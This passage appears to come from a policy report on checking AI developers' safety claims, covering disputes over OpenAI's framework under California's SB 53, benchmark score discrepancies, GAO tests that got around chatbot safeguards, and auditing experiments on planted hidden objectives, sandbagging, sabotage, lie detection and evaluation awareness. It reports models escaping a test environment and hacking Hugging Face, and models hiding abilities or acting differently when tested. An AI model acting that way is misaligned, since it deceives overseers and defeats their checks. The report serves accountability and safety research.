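A conflict at Google is harder to establish. The company promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini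 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is plausible, but confirming it would require Google's deployment records.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards the framework requires at that level.

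The accusation rests on two passages. The first is a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that gives the associated risk and required safeguards for each threshold. The safeguards for High cybersecurity capability include protections "against misalignment", meaning against a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI requires these for "large-scale internal deployment" and lists no other condition in that column. In the second passage, from the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. This monitoring seems to fall short of the framework's requirement.

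OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts supported that judgment, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

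The framework partly supports OpenAI. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table's risk column, where it explains why a model that could bypass safeguards would be dangerous, but not in the safeguards column. The framework also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked area, so the cybersecurity requirement would add very little if it too applied only to autonomous models.

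Long before the dispute, at least one outside reader interpreted the clause as the Midas Project does. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, though it hedges with "probably". On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better, but OpenAI's is not absurd.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone has to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's system card acknowledges that the company had no robust test for this and relied on proxies. The card also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks and find new results after tens of hours of analysis. This does not prove autonomy, because the card is unclear about how much people guided the work. OpenAI also applied a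 different standard of proof to each capability. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it treated a lack of evidence of long-range autonomy as enough to conclude that the model did not have it.

The texts largely establish what OpenAI had promised, but the remaining questions require other evidence. Drafts and internal messages from 2025 might show whether the company had always intended the narrower rule. Tests on the model could show how autonomous it was, and usage logs would show whether its internal deployment was "large-scale". California's Attorney General could seek such records, but his office declined to tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

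Others could soon hold OpenAI to its own explanation. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the incident behind the Attorney General's later subpoena. The models reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who argued that the condition OpenAI had laid down in February now clearly held. The incident involved different models, so it does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex. But if those models met OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, the safeguards would be required even on the company's own reading.

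Critics also argued that the models had reached "Critical", the higher danger level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that this was debatable, because one version of the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that another model, Astra, might be Critical. It had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while some work on Astra continued under stricter security. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had missed some training runs that used tools. A reader can compare these disclosures with the promise to halt, but cannot tell whether the new controls meet a Critical standard, because the framework does not define one.

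In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under California's SB 53. The new document keeps both cybersecurity thresholds almost word for word, but the table that contains them no longer lists any safeguards. Instead, OpenAI promises to tailor its measures to the model "as appropriate". In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but a breach of it may now be harder to pursue under the act because it is no longer the designated framework.

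Gallagher describes a similar move by Anthropic, which published a thinner compliance document shortly before SB 53 took effect and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. A law that makes companies keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less in the document it covers.

### Writing for machine readers

Companies also adjust their texts to their readers, including software. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) studied the annual and quarterly reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and used automated downloads to estimate how much of each company's readership was machines. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and changed their vocabulary.

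In 2011, two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and the list changed how investors' software measured tone. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on these words compared with words that only an older, general-purpose dictionary counted as negative. Human readers had no obvious reason to change how they reacted to the two sets of words, so the companies were most likely choosing their words for the software.

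Developers can also tailor their safety documents to score well. SaferAI publishes its criteria and suggests improvements for each company, which helps developers that only want a better score as much as those that want to manage risk better. A company at the median could triple its score, from 18 to 54 percent, by copying provisions its competitors have published. It could also have a language model grade each draft and revise until the grade went up, without changing anything it does.

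Some of those revisions might not need new promises. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested language models that judge the safety of other models' answers. These judges agreed with human raters 62 to 71 percent of the time, and surface features of the text affected their judgments. To test the effect of length, for instance, the study used a model to make answers wordier without adding information. The study did not cover safety frameworks, but a developer could easily exploit a scorer with the same weakness.

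In Cao and colleagues' study, the shift in tone was weaker among companies at higher risk of litigation. If the same holds for AI developers, legal liability should make them more careful about empty promises, though mainly in documents the law covers. A scorer can also reduce the benefit of flattering language by giving credit only for checkable details, such as the name of an outside tester or the date of a test.

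## Repeating developers' tests from outside

Anyone can check a reported test score by rerunning the test on the released model, given black-box access, the test questions and some money. Outsiders did this for several prominent results in 2025 and 2026 and often got a different score.

Most of these tests measured abilities that developers advertise, so a high score helped the company, but in a test of dangerous capability a low score helps. The same choices about how to run a test can raise or lower the score.

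### o3 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes FrontierMath as hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25 percent of them. *OpenAI’s o3*, by Crouse, reports that the released o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, tested it in April 2025.

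Epoch AI, which took no part in OpenAI's run, suggests three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. It may have let the model compute for longer, or it may have tested the model on an older set of 180 problems instead of the 290 that Epoch AI used.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which is about four times the standard error of the difference for sets of this size. The change of questions probably doesn't fully explain it either. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set of 290 included all 180, o3 would still score 15.5 percent with those 45 answers, even if it failed every added problem.

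The model had also changed. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI staff member, said the company had optimized the released o3 for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests, measured both versions itself, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) supports this explanation. The December preview scored 76 percent with limited computing power and 88 percent with the limits lifted. The released model scored 41 percent at its low setting and 53 percent at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview and that customers would not get the computing power the preview had used. It also said the preview had been trained on 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

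So OpenAI's 25 percent may well have been an honest score, but for a model and a budget that customers could not get.

Epoch AI's independence also had limits. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that the group had not explained this relationship clearly enough. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* also reports errors in 42 percent of the test's problems. In a June 2026 update, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Both o3 scores predate these corrections. Even if OpenAI and Epoch AI had got exactly the same score, the match would not have revealed the errors.

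### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their contests.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, which put the model second. Willison's *Llama 4* reproduces the launch text, which attributes the rating to "an experimental chat version". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. The ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat, since many models had nearly the same rating. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests, which showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily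 formatted answers with many emojis.

LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" (The Verge, copy in the AI Incident Database). Meta had some defense, because the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and the company had labeled this one experimental (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their software.

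Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as the company's chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

A careful reader could have noticed the word "experimental" on launch day, but could not have learned from the announcement how much the customization had helped. Finding that out required testing the released model.

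### Publishing the best of many results

Companies could test model variants privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the result of the one they preferred. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of about two million Arena contests and found 27 private Meta variants on the leaderboard in the month before the Llama 4 release. Google had 10 between January and March.

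This practice raises scores even if every variant is equally good, because each rating contains some luck and the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

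LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argues that the identical models' scores do not really differ, because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from luck. LMArena also says that any developer may test as many variants as the leaderboard's system can handle, and that it had helped Cohere, where several of the researchers work, to test nine. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard and LMArena was defending its own product.

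The main disagreement is about the size of the effect. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena responds that the size of the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in.

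A rough calculation suggests that the two sides' data are compatible. The identical models' scores had margins of error of about 21 points. If those are 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this effect of luck, which could bring the gain down to LMArena's figure. New votes would not remove the company's other advantage, the chance to find the variant that voters like best. LMArena approves of this because it thinks a benchmark should help companies identify their best models. It helps readers less if the company then releases a different variant, as Meta did.

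For companies that have tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. Willison thought its first reply had missed the main problem, that the unpublished scores stay hidden.

A developer could run a safety test several times and publish only the lowest result. Suppose a model's true success rate is 22 percent, the threshold for extra safeguards is 20 percent, and the test has 150 equally hard tasks. If the developer ran the test five times and published the lowest score, that score would average about 18 percent. Repeated runs on real tasks usually vary less than this, because some tasks are always easy and others always too hard, but if a model is close to the threshold, even a small variation can put its published score below it.

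### The changing scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and changed the scores in its announcement several times over the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. The score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8 percent to 78, then rose to 83, while Astra's stayed at 97.6.

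These FrontierMath scores come from a tier with only 41 private problems, so each problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points. Astra's score is consistent with 40 correct answers, and the fall in Fable's score is consistent with a drop from 36 correct answers to 32.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs, and that its corrections were meant to best estimate the performance available to users. Some of the corrections raised Anthropic's scores. But readers cannot do the same calculation for the hallucination rate because, according to Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the system card omits even the number of test items.

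Another correction concerned ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI raised the score of its older model GPT-5.6 Sol from 5.5 to 11.5 percent, then said it might reverse the increase because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The lower score is the right one for customers, but anyone assessing how dangerous the model could be inside OpenAI, or in the hands of someone who stole it, needs the higher one.

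### Why two honest scores can differ

These cases involve five causes, and a system card would have to contain different information for a reader to recognize each of them.

| Cause | Example | What the card would have to state |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Llama 4 Maverick ranked 2nd as submitted and 32nd as released | The exact version tested and any later changes |
| Elicitation | Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3 with standard tools and 99.9% with stronger ones | Prompts, tools, scaffold and number of attempts |
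| Computing budget | The o3 preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% without | Reasoning setting and limits on tokens, time or cost |
| Question subset | OpenAI may have tested o3 on 180 FrontierMath problems, while Epoch AI used 290 | The version of the question set, the number of items and whether the developer had access to them |
| Grading | Llama 4 Scout's score on one index rose from 36 to 43 | The scoring rule and the treatment of missing answers |

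The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, had been rejecting multiple-choice answers that Scout phrased as "The best answer is A", and that Scout's score rose once the firm accepted them.

Missing answers can matter even more. At its high setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of 100 tasks in ARC Prize's test and got 82 percent of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30 percent. ARC Prize excluded the result from its leaderboard, partly because the tasks o3 answered first tended to be easier.

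Outside testers can also introduce errors. Epoch AI's connection to Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed repeatedly on 10 of 290 problems. Epoch marked those problems as wrong, which could have lowered the model's score by up to 3 points.

If a card states all five conditions, an outsider can repeat the test under the same conditions. If the results then differ by more than chance would explain, somebody made a mistake or the card is wrong. If the card omits any of the conditions, the developer can attribute almost any difference in results to a difference in method, and no outsider can show otherwise. A card should also state how many runs the developer made and which of them it reported, because otherwise readers could mistake a lucky result for a typical one. The European code requires much of this detail, but only in the Model Report to the AI Office.

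### The GAO's covert tests

Safeguards are harder to express as a single score, but outsiders can test them too. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested those of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 16, 2026 and released on November 18, reports that all four produced feasible plans for attacks.

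GAO consulted experts and chose two attack scenarios, one meant to cause mass casualties and the other economic harm through the electrical grid. It picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but GAO says the platforms assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

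The safeguards responded in every case, for instance by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got around them with common techniques. A developer could therefore truthfully write in a system card that its model refuses such requests and that the company suspends accounts, even though a persistent user could still get a plan.

The covert design made these tests more realistic. A company that does not know about a test cannot supply a special version of its model, as Meta did with LMArena, or watch the tester's account more closely than others. GAO also did not need anything from the companies to run the tests.

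Even so, the tests support only limited conclusions. Four successes show that the safeguards can fail, but they do not give a failure rate. GAO's summary also does not compare its testers with people who used only a search engine. Each scenario covered two platforms, which is too few to rank the companies. The summary labels the platforms A to D, so readers cannot compare a result with that company's system card. Bot Mutiny reports that company officials generally said they would keep improving safety.

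### Proving a score without handing over the model

Outsiders can repeat a test only on a model they can use. A developer may refuse to hand over an unreleased model because the weights could leak, and a tester may refuse to hand over private questions because the developer could train on them. Cryptography and secure hardware can reduce both problems.

With cryptography, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the developer can't later substitute different ones without detection. The developer then runs the model on the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it performed the calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Software turns the model's calculations into a huge set of equations, and the verifier checks random combinations of them, so a false result would almost certainly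 fail. If the proof also covers the grading, anyone can confirm that the committed model solved 18 of 150 tasks.

*Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to package such proofs into certificates of a model's performance. The main obstacle is the computing time needed to produce the proofs. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, one proof for each of 290 problems would take about three days. Proving a whole evaluation of a frontier model this way would take far longer, because frontier models are generally much larger and may use up to a million tokens (word fragments) per problem on FrontierMath.

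Secure hardware requires less computation. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program and data it loaded. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running safety tests this way, so that the developer does not see the auditor's questions and the auditor does not see the weights. They built a prototype with Meta's Llama 3.1. On recent Nvidia chips, the protection typically slows a language model by only a few percent.

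In return, everyone has to trust the chip. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses inexpensive equipment to extract secret keys from protected servers. The attack requires physical access, which a developer has to any server in its own building. An auditor would therefore be safer using a server that a third party keeps.

Either method could show whether a particular model produced a particular score. In the Llama 4 case, a commitment would have shown that Meta had released a different model from the one on the leaderboard, if someone had compared the two. If customers can reach a model only through a company's servers, the company would also have to prove that its service runs the committed weights.

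But a proof can be valid even if the test is bad. If FrontierMath's answer key was wrong, a proof would have shown only that the model's answers didn't match it. A proof also can't show whether a better prompt would have doubled the score, whether the developer trained the model on the questions, or whether the model behaved differently because it recognized the test. A developer could also run 27 variants and prove only the most favorable result. To prevent this, an auditor could require a commitment before each test and a public list of all attempts, but the developer could still run tests in private first. The auditor would need records of the developer's computing use to detect those tests, or to detect a model for which the developer never published a commitment.

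## Controlled experiments: what auditors detect with different kinds of model access

Rerunning a published test can confirm or correct a score, but it reveals little about properties the test wasn't designed to find, such as a hidden goal or an ability the model shows only in some settings. To learn how well auditors find such properties, researchers plant one in a model and ask people or software to look for it. In these auditing games, the researchers know the right answer, so they can count detections and false alarms, which nobody can do for a commercial model.

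### The case against black-box audits

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, developers who let outsiders audit their leading models gave them black-box access and little else. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that this was inadequate. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors' findings depend on their guesses about which ones matter. Auditors also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

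Casper and colleagues argued that white-box access allows stronger attacks and can bring out dormant abilities. They also described "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and internal test results, which helps auditors trace a problem to its source and choose better tests. To limit the risk of leaks, they suggested letting auditors run any procedure on the model without being able to copy its weights.

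*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, works whatever the system's design, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the view that black-box access is not enough. Neither position settles which claims require deeper access, but experiments can help answer that.

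### Finding a hidden objective

Anthropic researchers ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a concealed objective, exploiting flaws in how its answers were rated, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), and all three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only send the model inputs and failed, a result also noted in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

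This result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it is weak evidence. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered more.

A later experiment suggests that training data can be valuable by itself. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that five black-box techniques never found a planted loyalty when the auditors did not know whom the model favored, but that a language model screening samples of the training data flagged planted examples.

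### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test, could produce a falsely reassuring score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. Most of the researchers who ran the study work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that scored below their true ability on at least one test and three that were benign. A blue team of about the same size had to identify which models were underperforming. In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also retrain the models.

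| Model | Truth | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

Without retraining, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised false alarms on all three benign models. It judged only Cedar, the sandbagger it missed, fit to deploy. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. With retraining, the team classified two models correctly, catching one sandbagger and raising two false alarms. The rules required at least 90 percent confidence to get credit for catching a sandbagger, so the team probably overstated its suspicions.

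The blue team had better evidence than its verdicts suggest. In the first phase, its probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception, gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But probes also reacted to harmless habits of speech in other models, so the team did not rely on them.

Retraining measured ability better than it detected sandbagging. Retraining a sandbagging model on a single correct worked example from a test brought it up to its full performance on that test, though the researchers established this for Oak only after the game because the blue team had run out of time. Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so a higher score after retraining does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

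This is less of a problem for a regulator. To decide whether a model crosses a danger threshold, the regulator needs the best score the model can reach and doesn't need to know why an earlier score was lower. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples from the test before measuring dangerous capabilities. But the training requires good examples, which are hard to produce for open-ended work such as research.

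The results depended heavily on how difficult the models were. In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team used only transcripts and prompts. It identified one of the two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms.

Statistical methods can detect underperformance fairly well without inside access to a model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a check that uses only a model's answers. It flags patterns of passed and failed test items that would be unusual among 171 ordinary models. With the false-alarm rate set at 10 percent, the check caught 57 of 61 runs across two kinds of underperformance, but only 11 of 31 runs of the third kind tested.

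If one model in twenty were sandbagging and the check caught 93 percent of them, about two-thirds of the models it flagged would still not be sandbagging. An auditor should therefore follow up a flag by asking for retraining access.

### What a summary can lose

Anthropic has also tested the audit it performs on its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. They did not train the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to review the results.

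The researcher classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

For the other two, the agent's notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the findings disappeared when it combined thousands of conversations into a summary. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations contained blatant sabotage and each scored 10 for misbehavior instead of 2, the average would rise by less than 0.1. All five models behaved erratically at times, which was enough to hide a change that small. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

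System cards consist largely of averages and summaries. Someone reading such a card for either of the two missed models could have checked every figure and found nothing wrong, even though the transcripts contained plain statements of intent to sabotage. A regulator that can request only a little extra evidence should ask for the most alarming transcripts as well as random ones. Random samples, which the European code requires, are better for estimating how often something happens but usually miss rare events.

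### When deeper access helps, and when it does not

Games with human teams are slow, and a team can't repeat one once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and had been trained not to admit it. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 combinations of tools. The researchers allowed ten guesses per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

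With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, a black-box tool that used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation, raised this to 58.0 percent. White-box tools did worse, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models easiest to audit. On the others, they made almost no difference or lowered it by up to 4 points. One tool, which altered activations to make the models more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3 percent. It often led models to report faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads.

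So white-box access can reveal a clue that the investigator fails to interpret correctly. In some attempts, a tool pointed almost directly at the hidden behavior and the investigator still guessed wrong. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools. The benchmark also gives no false-alarm rate for clean models, because every model in the main comparison had a hidden behavior.

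Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access to a model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own detection program. A different resource helped most with each of their three tasks.

In one task, auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detection program was reasonably large, while extra access usually reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because the gap between groups is in the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

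In another task, closer to checking a developer's word, the auditor had to tell whether the developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.50. Auditors who saw only the model's final yes-or-no answers did no better, however many queries they made. With full access to the model's internal layers, the average rose to about 0.69. These were tiny models with five inputs each, so the figures will not carry over to frontier models. The reason for the failure probably does carry over, since an auditor who sees only the answer cannot tell a plausible false one from a true one.

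The last task was to detect lies by four large language models. A detector trained on 3,000 transcripts without activations scored 0.90. One also given activations from a single layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000, and adding more layers barely improved the scores. When Goyal and colleagues tested the detectors on kinds of lies not in their training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For some kinds of lies, more access made the results worse, possibly because the detectors had learned details of the training examples unrelated to lying in general.

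Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a similar drop. They tested four lie detectors at the UK AI Security Institute and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Three of the detectors used activations or word probabilities. They typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but they scored between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65 on models that had learned to lie through training. The fourth, a language model that read the models' written reasoning, did better on the latter models, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

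Cooney and colleagues also repeated an earlier study, which had reported that a probe caught at least 96 percent of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, the probe caught 73 percent. They concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. If a developer wrote "our probes found no deception" in a system card, the statement would be weak reassurance even if true.

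### True scores and false conclusions

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested, undermines the assumption in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that a black-box audit faithfully shows how a system would behave in practice. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest.

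Li and colleagues also summarize measurements from 2025. On one benchmark, nine models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of its runs in some experiments. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Different studies use different transcripts and questions, so the scores of 0.83 and 0.89 do not establish a trend. Li and colleagues found that changing which model wrote the real-use transcripts could change the ranking of the models under test.

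These figures measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked. They do not show how often it considers the question unprompted, or whether it then behaves differently. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so a lack of remarks about testing is not reassuring.

If awareness of being tested does change behavior, a developer can report a score truthfully and still mislead readers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of test scenarios as tests, it will misbehave in 1 percent of all test scenarios, and the developer will report that figure in its system card. If it mistakes 10 percent of real situations for tests, it will misbehave in 4.5 percent of real use. A reader who took the reported 1 percent as the rate for real use would underestimate it by a factor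 of 4.5.

The same can happen with dangerous capabilities. If a hypothetical developer reports that its model solved 12 percent of tasks, against a threshold of 20, the count could be accurate even if the model would have solved 30 percent with full effort. Outside auditors who reran the test would probably get the same 12 percent, because the model would recognize the test again. Scores can also overstate what a test is supposed to measure, since a model may cheat because it knows it is taking a test, or misbehave because it knows that nothing in a simulation is real.

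Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish a measure of evaluation awareness next to each result, which would at least help readers judge how much to trust the result. White-box access permits a more direct check. Several research groups have located signals of awareness in a model's activations and changed its behavior by strengthening or suppressing them. An auditor could use this method to compare the model's behavior with and without the signal, but an outsider cannot do so on a closed model.

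### How well planted properties represent natural ones

All of these detection rates come from models that researchers altered on purpose, and it is unclear whether natural problems would be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind leaves concentrated traces inside a model, which could make a planted behavior easier to find than one that developed gradually. Taylor and colleagues note that natural problems could instead be easier to find, because a model that decided for itself to underperform might have to reason about it, and an auditor could read that reasoning.

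Models trained to lie for an experiment may not actually be lying. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. They surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs that the experiments assumed. If the models lacked those beliefs, a detector that flagged no lies may have worked correctly, and one that flagged their statements may have detected something other than lying.

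The results also depend heavily on which property is planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases. The auditing agent found racial bias more often than gender bias, and gender bias more often than age bias. Its black-box success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model expressed its bias in words. A high detection rate may therefore mean only that the planted models often expressed their biases.

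The samples are also small. The sandbagging game had one blue team and five models in its final round, and the saboteur game had one human auditor, who was checking his own employer's method. These experiments are good evidence that a method can fail, since one clear failure shows that, but much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed on a frontier model.

### Matching access to claims

The experiments do support a rough guide to which kind of access a claim requires.

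| Access | Claims it could test | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The conclusion follows from the reported figures | Summaries and averages exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs (Treutlein and colleagues) | Whether the figures reflect behavior outside the test |
| Black-box | The model treats groups alike; it does not openly misbehave | The best tool found 58% of hidden behaviors (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Behavior that the auditor's prompts never trigger |
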